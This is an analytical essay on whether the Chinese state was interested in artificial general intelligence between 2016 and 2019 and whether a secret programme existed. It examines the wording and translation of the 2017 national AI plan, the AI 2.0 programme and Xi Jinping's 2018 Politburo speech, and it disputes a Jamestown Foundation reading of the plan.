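# Chinese government interest in artificial general intelligence in the late 2010s, and what the public record says about a secret programme

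## What has to be judged, and the background needed to judge it

Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese government made artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority. The central text is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. The State Council's aim was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do, rather than only one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Analysts still disagree about whether Chinese leaders wanted AGI in those years, and whether part of the state was trying to build it out of public view.

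The disagreement has practical consequences, because worry about losing a race to China has led American commissions and think tanks to call for a government "AGI Manhattan project". The Wire China reported these calls in an article arguing that China does not appear to be racing at all. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that the Party-state regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. Both could be right, because the Party-state could want AGI without racing to build it.

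### Interest, a programme, a secret programme

The claim that requires the least proof is that the Chinese state was interested in AGI. It is true if officials with real standing wrote or said that they wanted general AI or research that would lead to it. The evidence is nearly all text: plans, speeches, and articles by government advisers. How well a text supports the claim depends on who wrote it, how much of it is about general AI, and whether the writer had AGI in mind at all.

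The claim that the state ran a programme to build AGI goes much further. Such a programme would have someone in charge, a budget, staff and a schedule, and its goal would be general intelligence itself rather than work that might one day contribute to it. Calls for proposals, lists of funded projects, the founding papers of institutes, purchases of computing hardware and published results can establish that such a programme existed, but strategy papers cannot. Government funding for face recognition, chips and brain research does not amount to an AGI programme, even if a later AGI effort could draw on all of them.

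The organisers of a secret programme would have withheld the direct documents, so an investigator has to look for side effects, such as scientists who stop publishing, hardware with no declared user, and leaks. A national-scale secret programme, meaning a hidden, centrally directed effort with large staff, budget and computing power, should leave many such traces. Small classified research, meaning secret work on general or brain-inspired AI by a few teams inside defence or state institutes, might leave none. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian and defence sectors, also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an openly published civilian project may have a military user.

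Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, tried to test whether China is now secretly sprinting towards AGI. He asked whether Beijing was importing as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, taking data centres away from firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, or pushing Chinese laboratories to stop releasing their models openly. He found none of these. The tests are sensible for 2026 but work poorly for 2017, when few people anywhere thought that general intelligence would come from enormous training runs. Chan also pointed out that Chinese officials use the term AGI in public, which would be odd if they wanted to hide the goal. This is evidence against a hidden interest, but weaker evidence against a hidden programme, since a government can talk freely about a goal and keep the work secret.

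William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that things in China happen by plan and that the country is "not reticent" about announcing its plans. If so, the lack of any announcement is some evidence against a large civilian programme, but much weaker evidence against a programme in a defence laboratory. In a longer survey, *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory.

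A secret programme to build artificial general intelligence implies that somebody in authority wanted it, but official interest does not imply that a programme existed, and a programme need not have been secret. It would be a mistake to use a phrase in a plan to prove interest, assume that a programme followed, and then treat the failure to find one as a sign that it was secret.

An online discussion from 2026 shows how quickly the first part of that can happen. The discussion, titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, was based on less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One commenter replied that the Chinese phrase had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and was better translated as "general-purpose" AI. Another answered that a five-year plan commits resources in a way that the 2017 Plan did not. They were right to argue about what the words mean and what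 kind of document they appear in.

### What the words meant in 2017

The Chinese for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It began as a technical term, proposed by the AI researcher Pei Wang for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s, according to Hannas and Chang in the interview Kuo published as *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. But 通用 is also an everyday word for anything with many uses, so a reader who doesn't know the technical term can take the phrase to mean software that does more than one job. Translators choose among "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" according to context, as Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. DigiChina's *Full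 Translation* (2017), the standard English version of the 2017 Plan, uses "common AI", which English readers are unlikely to connect with AGI.

Specialists have not settled what the Chinese phrase means either. After reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it stands for a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match human intelligence, fall short of it or exceed it. Translators at CSET adopted that reading and write "general purpose AI". Yet in the later interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang said that their team had by then studied thousands of documents, that the Chinese and English terms were interchangeable, and that "AGI" often follows the Chinese term in brackets. The two positions are closer than they look, because the 2022 objection was mainly to the English term's associations with consciousness, morality and likeness to people.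 Still, the same analysts stressed the difference in one place and dismissed it in another, so the phrase alone is weak evidence, and readers have to judge its meaning from the surrounding sentences.

CESI's white paper on AI standards, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), is a better guide to the period. CESI, a think tank under China's industry ministry, drafted it with Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Baidu, Huawei and others, including the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. The paper divides AI into weak and strong. It defines weak AI (弱人工智能) as AI that only looks intelligent, and puts every existing system in this category because each performed a particular function. It defines strong AI (强人工智能) as AI that really thinks and has perception and self-awareness, whether or not it reasons as humans do. It then gives 通用人工智能, 强人工智能 and 类人智能 ("human-like intelligence")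 as interchangeable names for AI that reaches the human level, adapts to challenges from its surroundings and is aware of itself.

This idea requires self-awareness, so it is more demanding than AGI as defined above, which needs no consciousness. Elsewhere in Chinese debate, strong AI and AGI are not always synonyms, and a writer who dismisses conscious machines has not necessarily dismissed broadly capable ones. CESI saw little progress towards strong AI and cited American experts who put it at least several decades away. An informed official in 2017 who took 通用人工智能 to mean strong AI would have thought of something remote and philosophically disputed. By 2023, the *People's Daily* was explaining the term, in an article that Chan translates, as a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks. That description reflects the age of chatbots, and readers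 can easily project it onto texts written before large language models had made "general" AI concrete.

Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) covers computing methods and chips modelled on the brain. Chinese policy connects it with general intelligence more often than any other line of research, and CESI's drafters explained the connection. On the mainstream view, they wrote, nobody can build strong AI before understanding how the brain produces intelligence, and most brain scientists expect that understanding to take centuries, if it comes at all. The drafters described an alternative, which they summed up as structure first, function later. Engineers would build better instruments for examining the brain, map its structure, build a device that copies its neurons and networks, and then train the device through stimulation and interaction until human-like intelligence appeared. The drafters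 thought the engineering feasible within decades.

Most work labelled "brain-inspired" is not that ambitious. Hannas and colleagues found three uses of the term in Chinese research. Some teams run mathematical descriptions of real brain processes on computers. Others write ordinary learning algorithms and point to a loose resemblance to the brain. Still others apply the term to any attempt at machine intelligence, on the grounds that intelligence first came from brains. A grant for "brain-inspired" work may therefore have paid for brain simulation or for image recognition. Translation can also make the Chinese text sound much more like AGI than it does in the original. In the 2017 Plan's opening survey of the field, the DigiChina version translates 类脑智能, "brain-inspired intelligence", as "human-like intelligence".

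Hybrid-augmented intelligence, 混合增强智能, means systems that combine people and machines so that the pair performs better than either alone. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *混合-增强智能*, accepted that the long-term goal of AI is a machine that learns and thinks like a person, but argued that many human problems are so uncertain and open-ended that no machine, however intelligent, can replace people completely. They proposed either keeping a person in the loop or building models of human cognition, such as intuitive reasoning and memory, into machine-learning systems. The first approach is close to an alternative to AGI, while the second is closer to a step towards it. This was not a fringe position, since the lead author, Zheng Nanning, later sat on the government's advisory committee for the 2017 Plan.

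"New generation" (新一代) does not mean "general". When the 2017 Plan came out, Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, explained the phrase in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) by listing features such as deep learning, the combination of several disciplines and human-machine collaboration.

### Which documents bind, which pay and which signal

The Communist Party is at the top of China's political system. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, its Politburo, which had 24 members in 2023, brings together senior figures from the Party, state and army, and a smaller Standing Committee, now seven people under Xi Jinping, meets about once a week. The public learns what these leaders want from meeting summaries, reports of study sessions and speeches. A text the leaders have approved together outranks the remarks of any one of them.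 These statements carry no budget and place no legal duty on companies, but lower-level officials act on them. Heide gives an example from 2023, when the Politburo first included a sentence promoting general AI in a meeting summary. Within weeks, the Beijing city government published measures promising subsidies and shared computing power to teams building large models.

State Council plans turn priorities into instructions. The covering notice to the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the Chinese text of the 2017 Plan, is addressed to every provincial government, every ministry and every institution directly under the State Council, with a request to implement the plan carefully. The plan therefore binds officials, but it does not bind firms or laboratories as a statute would, and China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) files it under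 "Government policy". An instruction also does not guarantee a result. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, asked whether the 2017 Plan would end like earlier national pushes on the internet of things and big data, which seemed to have petered out. The notice also carries a line marking it for public release, which suggests that some State Council documents are not made public.

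China's five-year plans rank above plans for single sectors and guide policy as a whole. DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest plan examines its targets and the tools the government is likely to use.

Ministries then write action plans for the people they supervise. SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021) describes one that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued for 2018–2020. It named eight kinds of product, including smart vehicles, drones, translation systems and software that helps doctors read medical images. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents it as one of several documents that add detail to the 2017 Plan, with some concrete measures of progress. The Ministry of Education sent a similar plan, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), to provincial education departments and its own universities. A ministry's own offices and institutions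 have to take such a plan seriously, but for everyone else it is mostly guidance on where support will go.

The Ministry of Science and Technology controls most central government research funding, by Triolo and Goodrich's account, while the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, can give companies grants quickly and largely at its own discretion. Both publish project guidelines, which tell applicants what they must deliver. The largest sums go to megaprojects, which are large state research projects under central planning. Guidelines and the awards that follow them are better evidence of a programme than any speech, because they record what the state is buying.

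Local measures varied in how much money was behind them. A development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced an AI industrial park that, as far as Triolo and Goodrich could see, had no major resources behind it. Most local plans repeated the national themes and added some praise for local industry, so a phrase from the 2017 Plan that appears in ten cities' plans does not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. White papers like CESI's are not binding and provide no funding, but they are useful for finding out what a word meant.

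A document's political rank is therefore a poor guide to what it can prove. If the Politburo mentioned AGI, that would be strong evidence of interest but weak evidence of a programme. A funded call for proposals that specified a general AI system would strongly suggest a programme, even if no leader had ever used the term.

### The documents, 2015 to 2019

Most of the entries up to the end of 2017 come from Triolo and Goodrich's table of policy documents. *AI scientific policies in China* (Chang and Zhang, 2020) dates the 2016 science and technology plan to January, but The Diplomat (2018) dates it to August, the date used here. "AI 2.0" is the research programme that scientists at the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed in 2015–2016.

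- **May 2015:** Made in China 2025, State Council.
- **July 2015:** Internet Plus action plan, State Council.
- **May 2016:** "Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Implementation Plan, National Development and Reform Commission.
- **August 2016:** 13th Five-Year National Science and Technology Innovation Plan, State Council, with 15 "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" megaprojects.
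- **May 2017:** Announcement of AI 2.0 as a sixteenth megaproject, Ministry of Science and Technology.
- **July 2017:** The 2017 Plan, State Council.
- **July 2017:** Guidelines for 2017 projects on intelligent robotics and other topics, Ministry of Science and Technology.
- **October 2017:** Application requirements for AI projects in 2018, National Development and Reform Commission.
- **November 2017:** Implementing opinions on new-generation AI, Shanghai city government.
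- **December 2017:** Three-year action plan for the AI industry (2018–2020), Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- **January 2018:** White paper on AI standardization, CESI.
- **April 2018:** AI innovation action plan for universities, Ministry of Education.
- **2018:** Briefing on AI for senior officials, in English as DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.
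- **October 2018:** Xi Jinping's speech to a Politburo study session on AI.
- **July 2019:** Defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, State Council Information Office.

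## How the 2017 national plan was written and what it says about general AI

The State Council issued the 2017 Plan after more than two years of proposals from companies, ministries and scientists. One of the earliest came from Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu. In March 2015 he proposed a state project called the "China Brain" at the annual session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body on which he sat. He wanted the state to help capable companies build a shared platform of data and computing power, which Baidu was an obvious candidate to run. The uses he named included self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, drones, and robots for the army and for civilians.

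Chinese engineers and officials also use "brain" for software that controls something, so the name doesn't necessarily mean an attempt to build an artificial mind. The 2017 Plan, for example, calls for a "driving brain" (驾驶脑) that keeps a person in the loop. Li's list of uses fits this everyday sense much better than it fits AGI.

Much of Li's platform appeared in policy fourteen months later, whether or not officials took the idea from him. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission issued a plan, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, that promised open libraries of training data and new computing clusters for "ultra-large-scale deep learning". (Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data.) Most of the plan's nine projects were for products such as smart homes, cars, drones, security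 systems, wearable devices and robots. Officials wanted Chinese AI to reach the international level by 2018, with a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan.

That plan does not mention AGI. In two sentences, officials asked for work on brain-inspired computing systems and for platforms that would simulate how a real brain's nervous system processes information. CSET's translators write "general purpose technologies" at one point, but the phrase comes between basic theories and applied technologies in a list, and it means techniques with many uses. So by mid-2016, officials were willing to support some brain simulation as a minor part of a plan about products.

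Two months earlier, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had caused a sensation by beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017 it also beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, at Wuzhen in eastern China. The matches could have had some effect on Chinese policy, but the dates do not fit well with the popular account that they were China's "Sputnik moment", the shock that pushed Beijing into a race. Li made his proposal a year before the first match, and the Ministry of Science and Technology announced the AI 2.0 megaproject in the same month as the second. The 2017 Plan does not mention AlphaGo.

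Pan (2016), *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, the paper that set out the programme, is a better guide to what policy advisers learned from AlphaGo. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wrote that the match had shocked much of the media, and he quoted scientists' warnings that AI could end the human race. But he discussed AlphaGo's technology as an example of turning big data into knowledge, and expressed no alarm about foreign superintelligence. His next example was DeepMind software that adjusted 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans and windows, and improved its power efficiency by 15 per cent. He argued that Chinese data centres needed something similar because together they consumed as much electricity as the Three Gorges power station generated.

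The research topics in the Chinese text of the 2017 Plan include deep reinforcement learning, a method AlphaGo used, in which a program improves by trial and error. They also include decision-making with incomplete information, a natural next problem after Go, where both players can see the whole board. AlphaGo may well have made it easier to interest officials in AI, but neither Pan's paper nor the Plan suggests that it turned them towards AGI.

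### Why AI 2.0 joined people to machines

Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that for general intelligence this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". By that estimate, it was unlikely before the late 2070s, more than forty years after the 2017 Plan's final deadline.

His reasons were partly historical. He described three setbacks in the history of AI, beginning with a 1973 British report in which James Lighthill called robot research a spectacular disappointment. In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began work on a "fifth-generation" computer that would reason with knowledge, listen and speak. The ministry spent 850 million dollars in ten years without a breakthrough on the key problems. From 1984 American researchers hoping to reach human-level reasoning tried to write down all of human common sense by hand in a database called Cyc, but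 search engines and big data overtook the project.

The Japanese project and Cyc were both attempts at something close to general intelligence, and the Japanese project was also a state programme with a large budget. Pan treated them as warnings. He concluded from the Japanese case that innovation and software should lead and hardware should follow, and from Cyc that machines should gather knowledge from their surroundings instead of taking it from human experts. An adviser who wanted the Chinese state to fund a direct attempt at AGI would be very unlikely to choose these examples.

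Pan also believed that demand from society drives AI more strongly than scientific curiosity does. He said Chinese society needed better hospitals, transport, factories and city management. More than 330 Chinese cities were already building "intelligent city" systems, in a market that he put at over 80 billion yuan. He therefore argued that the goal of AI had changed from making a computer simulate human intelligence to building systems that combine people with machines, systems that organise large crowds over the internet, and still larger systems such as intelligent cities.

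Pan also wrote that most robots modelled on living creatures had failed in practice, and that the American military had tried a walking "mechanical mule" before returning to unmanned combat vehicles. Drones and driverless vehicles had advanced much faster. He applied similar reasoning to minds. Because human intelligence is biological and differs from machine intelligence, he argued, a partnership could achieve more than either alone, which he wrote as "1 + 1 > 2". His examples were wearable devices, smart vehicles, exoskeletons and surgery performed jointly by doctors and machines.

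Pan still called the simulation of human intelligence important, and he did not oppose general AI. He wanted machine learning to become "both explainable and more general", but he was talking about improving a method, and he put his main effort elsewhere. Others shared this preference. In his acknowledgements, Pan wrote that he could not have completed the work without Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, the academy's president, and he thanked Zheng Nanning, Gao Wen, Li Bohu and others for their conversations. Zheng was lead author on the paper about hybrid-augmented intelligence described earlier.

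American officials took a similar view in October 2016, when the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a strategic plan for federally funded research. Its National Science and Technology Council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, two senior White House technology officials wrote that AI was very unlikely to match or exceed people across many fields within twenty years. The council added that long-term fears about superintelligent machines should have almost no effect on current policy, because the government should do nearly the same things in the short and medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

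The council was much keener on teams of people and machines. It described a study of lymph-node images in which AI made errors in 7.5 per cent of cases and pathologists in 3.5 per cent. When they worked together, the error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, a good illustration of Pan's "1 + 1 > 2".

How much the American reports influenced the Chinese drafters is uncertain. None of the 27 references in Pan's paper is to a White House report. The 2017 Plan says that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy and hurrying to issue plans, which fits the American documents, but it names no country. The American reports contained little to encourage a bid for AGI, though the drafters could have found the vocabulary for it there. A Chinese translation of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, hosted by Beijing Normal University, uses 通用人工智能 for AI at the human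 level in many fields and gives it as another name for 强人工智能 (strong AI).

### What the State Council took from AI 2.0

Pan provisionally defined AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI", and the State Council used "new generation" in the title of the 2017 Plan. Pan also named five research directions: intelligence based on big data, internet crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence (which combines text, images, sound and video), human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, and autonomous systems. The plan's goals for 2020 include the same five.

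The drafters then added three fields of their own: advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. The plan lists the five fields from AI 2.0 under theory with clear practical aims, which might upgrade existing technology, and the three additions under frontier theory, which might change the whole paradigm of AI. The only phrase in the plan that may refer to AGI is in the practical group, although the frontier group would be the more natural place to look for it.

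### The one phrase that may mean AGI

The Chinese text of the plan uses the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") once, in Box 1, which lists research topics in basic theory under eight numbered items. The term appears in the last of the five topics under item 1, on big-data intelligence: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory"), followed by "and so on".

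The phrase begins with 数据驱动的 ("data-driven"), followed by 通用 ("general") and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), and ends with the words for "mathematical models and theories". It is unclear whether 通用 describes "artificial intelligence" or "models". If it describes "artificial intelligence", the State Council was asking scientists to study the mathematics of general AI. If it describes "models", the State Council was asking for mathematical models that serve many kinds of AI. The English phrase "general AI models" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean models of general AI or general models for AI.

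Translators have rendered the phrase differently. Besides DigiChina's version, there is the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and a provisional Japanese translation by the Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology. The table compares how they translate this phrase and a phrase in item 4 that also contains 通用.

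| Version | Box 1, item 1 | Box 1, item 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | 群体智能通用计算范式与模型 |
| DigiChina | data-driven common AI data models and theories | common swarm intelligence computing paradigms and models |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory | group intelligent general computing paradigm and model |
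| NEDO | データ駆動の汎用人工知能数学モデル及び理論 | 群知能（SI）汎用計算パラダイム及びモデル |

Item 4 is the best evidence that item 1 means general AI. In item 4, the drafters put 通用 after 群体智能 ("swarm intelligence" or "crowd intelligence") and directly before "computing paradigms and models", so it can only describe the paradigms and models. If they had wanted 通用 to describe the models in item 1, the matching order would have been 人工智能通用数学模型, "general mathematical models of AI". Instead, they put 通用 before "artificial intelligence", where the two words form an established technical term. DigiChina's English translation loses this contrast because "common" comes first in both phrases.

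Another passage in the same text supports the opposite reading. The drafters asked for a 通用混合计算架构, a "general-purpose hybrid computing architecture". Here 通用 comes first but describes the last noun, "architecture", and nobody would take it to mean "general hybridity". Item 1 could use 通用 in the same way.

The translations don't settle the matter. The Foundation's version is rough. It begins item 1 with "This paper studies", a stock phrase from scientific abstracts that makes no sense in a government plan, so its use of "general artificial intelligence" may not reflect much thought about the grammar. NEDO's Japanese version uses 汎用人工知能, the usual Japanese term for AGI, but it is still ambiguous because the translators mostly replaced each Chinese term with its Japanese equivalent and kept the order. DigiChina's "common" is not a firm guide either, since the same translators mistranslated "mathematical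 models" as "data models".

The word order and the existence of the technical term make "general AI" the more likely reading, but not a certain one. The phrase is a minor part of the plan. It refers to work on mathematics and theory, comes last in its item, and is not mentioned again. In its main text, the plan's description of big-data intelligence calls for progress on unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) and reasoning, models built around understanding language, and systems that can go from data to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions. The plan, written in 2017, does not call this general AI, though a reader today may see large language models in the description.

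The plan also does not record who proposed the phrase. A single scientist interested in AGI could have suggested it, and the officials who approved the final text may never have considered it. The phrase is reasonable evidence that general AI was a respectable research topic in 2017, but it does little to show that the State Council wanted AGI.

### How a text search goes wrong

A search of the plan's Chinese text for 强人工智能, "strong AI", returns about a dozen matches, none of which mean strong AI. Chinese is written without spaces, and the verbs 加强 ("strengthen") and 增强 ("enhance") both end in 强 ("strong"). When the object of either verb begins with 人工智能 ("AI"), the end of the verb and the start of the object together form the characters for "strong AI".

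One of these false hits is in a heading, 加强人工智能领域军民融合, which means "strengthen military-civil fusion in the field of AI". Someone searching carelessly would mistake it for a heading about strong AI and the military. Others are in sentences about strengthening AI standards, intellectual property protection and worker training.

The same search can also miss the plan's use of 通用人工智能 (general AI). In the copy hosted by the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a line break splits off the phrase's last character. A simple search of that copy would wrongly return no results for general AI and about a dozen for strong AI.

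A search for "general" in DigiChina's English translation finds a box that has nothing to do with AGI and misses the phrase in item 1 that might refer to it. Box 2 is titled "Key General Technologies", but the Chinese word there is 共性, "shared", and the box lists techniques that many applications have in common, such as language processing and chips. The word 通用 appears six times in the Chinese text. Apart from the phrase in item 1, it describes computing paradigms, a computing architecture, software, technical standards and chips.

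### Bolder passages in the plan

Some passages in the 2017 Plan that don't use the term 通用人工智能 are more ambitious than the one that does. The boldest calls for hybrid-augmented intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" (接近或超过) the level of human intelligence.

This could be Pan's "1 + 1 > 2" in official language. A hybrid system includes a person, so a good one ought to perform better than a person alone. That explains "exceed" but not "approach". A system with a competent person in it already starts at roughly the human level, so "approach" makes sense only if the drafters were thinking mainly of the machine. The methods they listed alongside, such as intuitive reasoning, causal models and memory, are machine methods, and they match the second of Zheng's two approaches. Read that way, the sentence comes closer to AGI than anything in Box 1. But the drafters gave no date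 or test, and did not specify how many tasks such a system should handle.

The plan also referred fairly routinely to "exceeding" human ability. Just before this sentence, it called for "superhuman" perception (超人感知) of large and fast-changing scenes, and in Box 1 it called for sensing beyond human eyesight. A camera network can meet that standard without general intelligence.

The phrase "strong generalization" (强泛化能力) refers to generalisation in the machine-learning sense, not to general AI. The drafters wanted advanced machine learning to produce AI that is easy to interpret and generalises well. A model generalises if it gives accurate results on cases that were not in its training data, which *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes as the aim of machine learning as a whole. A program that reads X-rays generalises if it works on patients from a new hospital, even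 if it can read nothing else. The Chinese word is 泛化 (generalisation), not 通用 (general-purpose), and NEDO's Japanese translation likewise uses 汎化 here and 汎用 in Box 1.

Pan's paper probably explains why the drafters put the two qualities together. Pan complained that deep-learning models were "hard to explain and generalize", and the plan calls for AI without those two faults. Better generalisation would help anyone trying to build AGI, but it would also help anyone building a face-recognition system, so the phrase doesn't show which of them the drafters had in mind.

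Brain-inspired intelligence is harder to judge. The 2017 Plan leaves it out of the 2020 goals and lists it first among four fields in which China should achieve major breakthroughs by 2030, ahead of autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. The drafters evidently expected it to take longer. The plan's section on chips calls for brain-inspired systems that understand information from several senses, reason with common sense and have a capacity for "intelligence growth" (智能增长). The builders of Cyc tried and failed to give it common sense, and a machine whose intelligence grows would be more than a specialised tool.

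If the State Council supported a route to general intelligence in 2017, it was most likely brain-inspired research. Six months later, CESI described copying the brain as a practical way to achieve strong AI. But the State Council did not define what would count as a breakthrough, and a more efficient chip might have qualified. The kind of brain-inspired research the state later funded is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the wording of the goal.

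In the section on law and ethics, the drafters called for more research on 机器人异化, "robot alienation", as a problem that all countries share. 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marxist theory, in which the things people make come to dominate them as a hostile power. Applied to robots, it most naturally suggests machines that escape human control, though the drafters did not explain it and may have had a vaguer social worry in mind. The phrase shows that someone involved had thought about machines powerful enough to cause such a problem, but it is not evidence of a plan to build them. American officials discussed runaway superintelligence at greater length while telling policymakers to give it little attention. The Chinese drafters' priorities for risk were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

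### Targets, markets and open source

The State Council was far more exact about economic targets, setting a minimum size for China's core AI industry and for related industries at each of the plan's three stages.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

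Officials can check such figures and hold each other to them once they have agreed which firms to count. The drafters also set exact targets for technology when they had a product in mind. They wanted knowledge graphs, databases of facts and the links between them, to cover billions of entities, and crowd-intelligence systems to work with tens of millions of participants. The 2017 Plan gives no figure, date, test or responsible institution for general AI. The drafters also left general AI out of their list of the contents of the new AI megaproject.

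Two of the plan's four basic principles make a directed AGI effort even less likely. The "market-led" principle gives companies the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards, and gives government responsibility for planning, policy support, safety and regulation. A state that had settled on AGI would not have left the choice of route to companies whose customers wanted speech recognition and delivery robots. The "open-source and open" principle calls for companies, universities and users to create and share technology together, and the plan also calls for the megaproject to share its theories and common techniques.

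These principles allow for state direction. The drafters also praised socialism's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, and used the same slogan to describe how the megaproject should work. They promised to support original research on which scientists disagreed, a description that fitted AGI very well in 2017. The open-source principle also calls for military and civilian bodies to share their results and resources, so openness in this plan is compatible with military use. A laboratory that wanted to work on general AI could have found a sentence in the plan to justify its application, but so could laboratories working on polar robots or smart greenhouses, which the drafters mentioned by name.

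### The claim that general intelligence was a core target

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, gives much more weight to the plan's wording in an October 2025 article for the foundation. He writes that the State Council defined new-generation AI to include the general AI phrase in Box 1 and AI with strong generalisation. He argues that this definition established "generalizable intelligence as a core research target and policy horizon".

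Neither quotation supports that conclusion. In Box 1, the State Council listed dozens of research topics and did not define new-generation AI. If being listed there made a topic a core target, quantum models of thought and the sensing of natural sounds would be core targets too. The second quotation is about accuracy on new data. Johnson links the two with the word "generalizable", which makes a technical property of machine-learning models sound like another name for AGI.

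He also writes that the Party's use of "frontier" has always included AGI models. The 2017 Plan does have a group of frontier theories, which includes strong generalisation. But the phrase about general AI comes under big-data intelligence, which is in the group with clear practical aims.

A few paragraphs later, Johnson nearly withdraws the claim. He writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, but the 2017 national plan he has just quoted contains those exact characters. His later sentence is wrong if the phrase in Box 1 names AGI. Otherwise, the Jamestown Foundation's case for a core target loses its main support and rests on a misunderstanding of "generalization".

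Johnson may mean that no policy document of those years named AGI as a goal, though one mentioned it as a subject for research. That would be accurate, and it would fit his description of AGI as an "implicit" horizon that became explicit policy after 2020. But calling AGI an implicit horizon is a much weaker claim than calling it a core target, and the wording of the 2017 Plan is not enough to establish even the weaker claim. To support it, he would need statements from 2017 or 2018 in which people with influence over the plan said it should lead to general intelligence.

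## What Chinese leaders, advisers and scientists said about AGI in 2018 and 2019

After the 2017 Plan took effect, some of the scientists who advised China's leaders discussed general AI openly, and one told the country's legislators that the field was bound to move towards it. Xi Jinping's words carried far more weight, but the published account of his main speech on AI does not mention general AI.

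### Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo

Xi gave the speech on 31 October 2018 at a Politburo study session on AI. According to CSET (2025), the Politburo under Xi has held these sessions roughly every six weeks. Each covers one policy issue, with a lecture by one or more outside experts followed by a speech from Xi. The 2018 session was the ninth since a new Politburo had taken office a year earlier, so AI was one of about nine subjects the leaders studied that year. They clearly took it seriously, but they did not hold another study session on it until 2025.

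DigiChina, which translated Xinhua's report of the session, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says such meetings also send signals to lower officials, help leaders agree among themselves, make policy easier to carry out and improve the leaders' image. Xi told officials at every level to study the leading edge of science and increase their support for AI, so the published version of his speech was partly an instruction to officials outside the Politburo.

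Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it would pull other industries along. He said China needed AI to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology, and had to keep the critical technologies under its own control. He came closest to AGI in a passage on basic research, where he said the state should support scientists who charged into the "no man's land" beyond the frontier of AI, and asked for "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems.

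Most of the speech was about using AI. Xi wanted it in farming, manufacturing and services, in education, health care, housing, transport, care for the elderly and disabled, and domestic service, and in government offices, city management and public security. He said research should be "guided by demand and driven by the market". He listed the new characteristics of AI as deep learning, the convergence of disciplines, human-machine cooperation, group intelligence and autonomous operation. The last three are close to research directions in Pan Yunhe's AI 2.0, so Xi was describing the field much as the Chinese Academy of Engineering had two years earlier.

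Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation writes that the speech's emphasis on combining disciplines, leading in theory and controlling key technologies "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". But a leader could make the same three demands of quantum computing or new materials without having AGI in mind. The "no man's land" is a metaphor for research that nobody has done yet, and Xi did not say which research he meant. Johnson's reading is possible, since AGI was unexplored in 2018, but nothing in Xinhua's report of the speech makes more sense if Xi wanted AGI than if he didn't.

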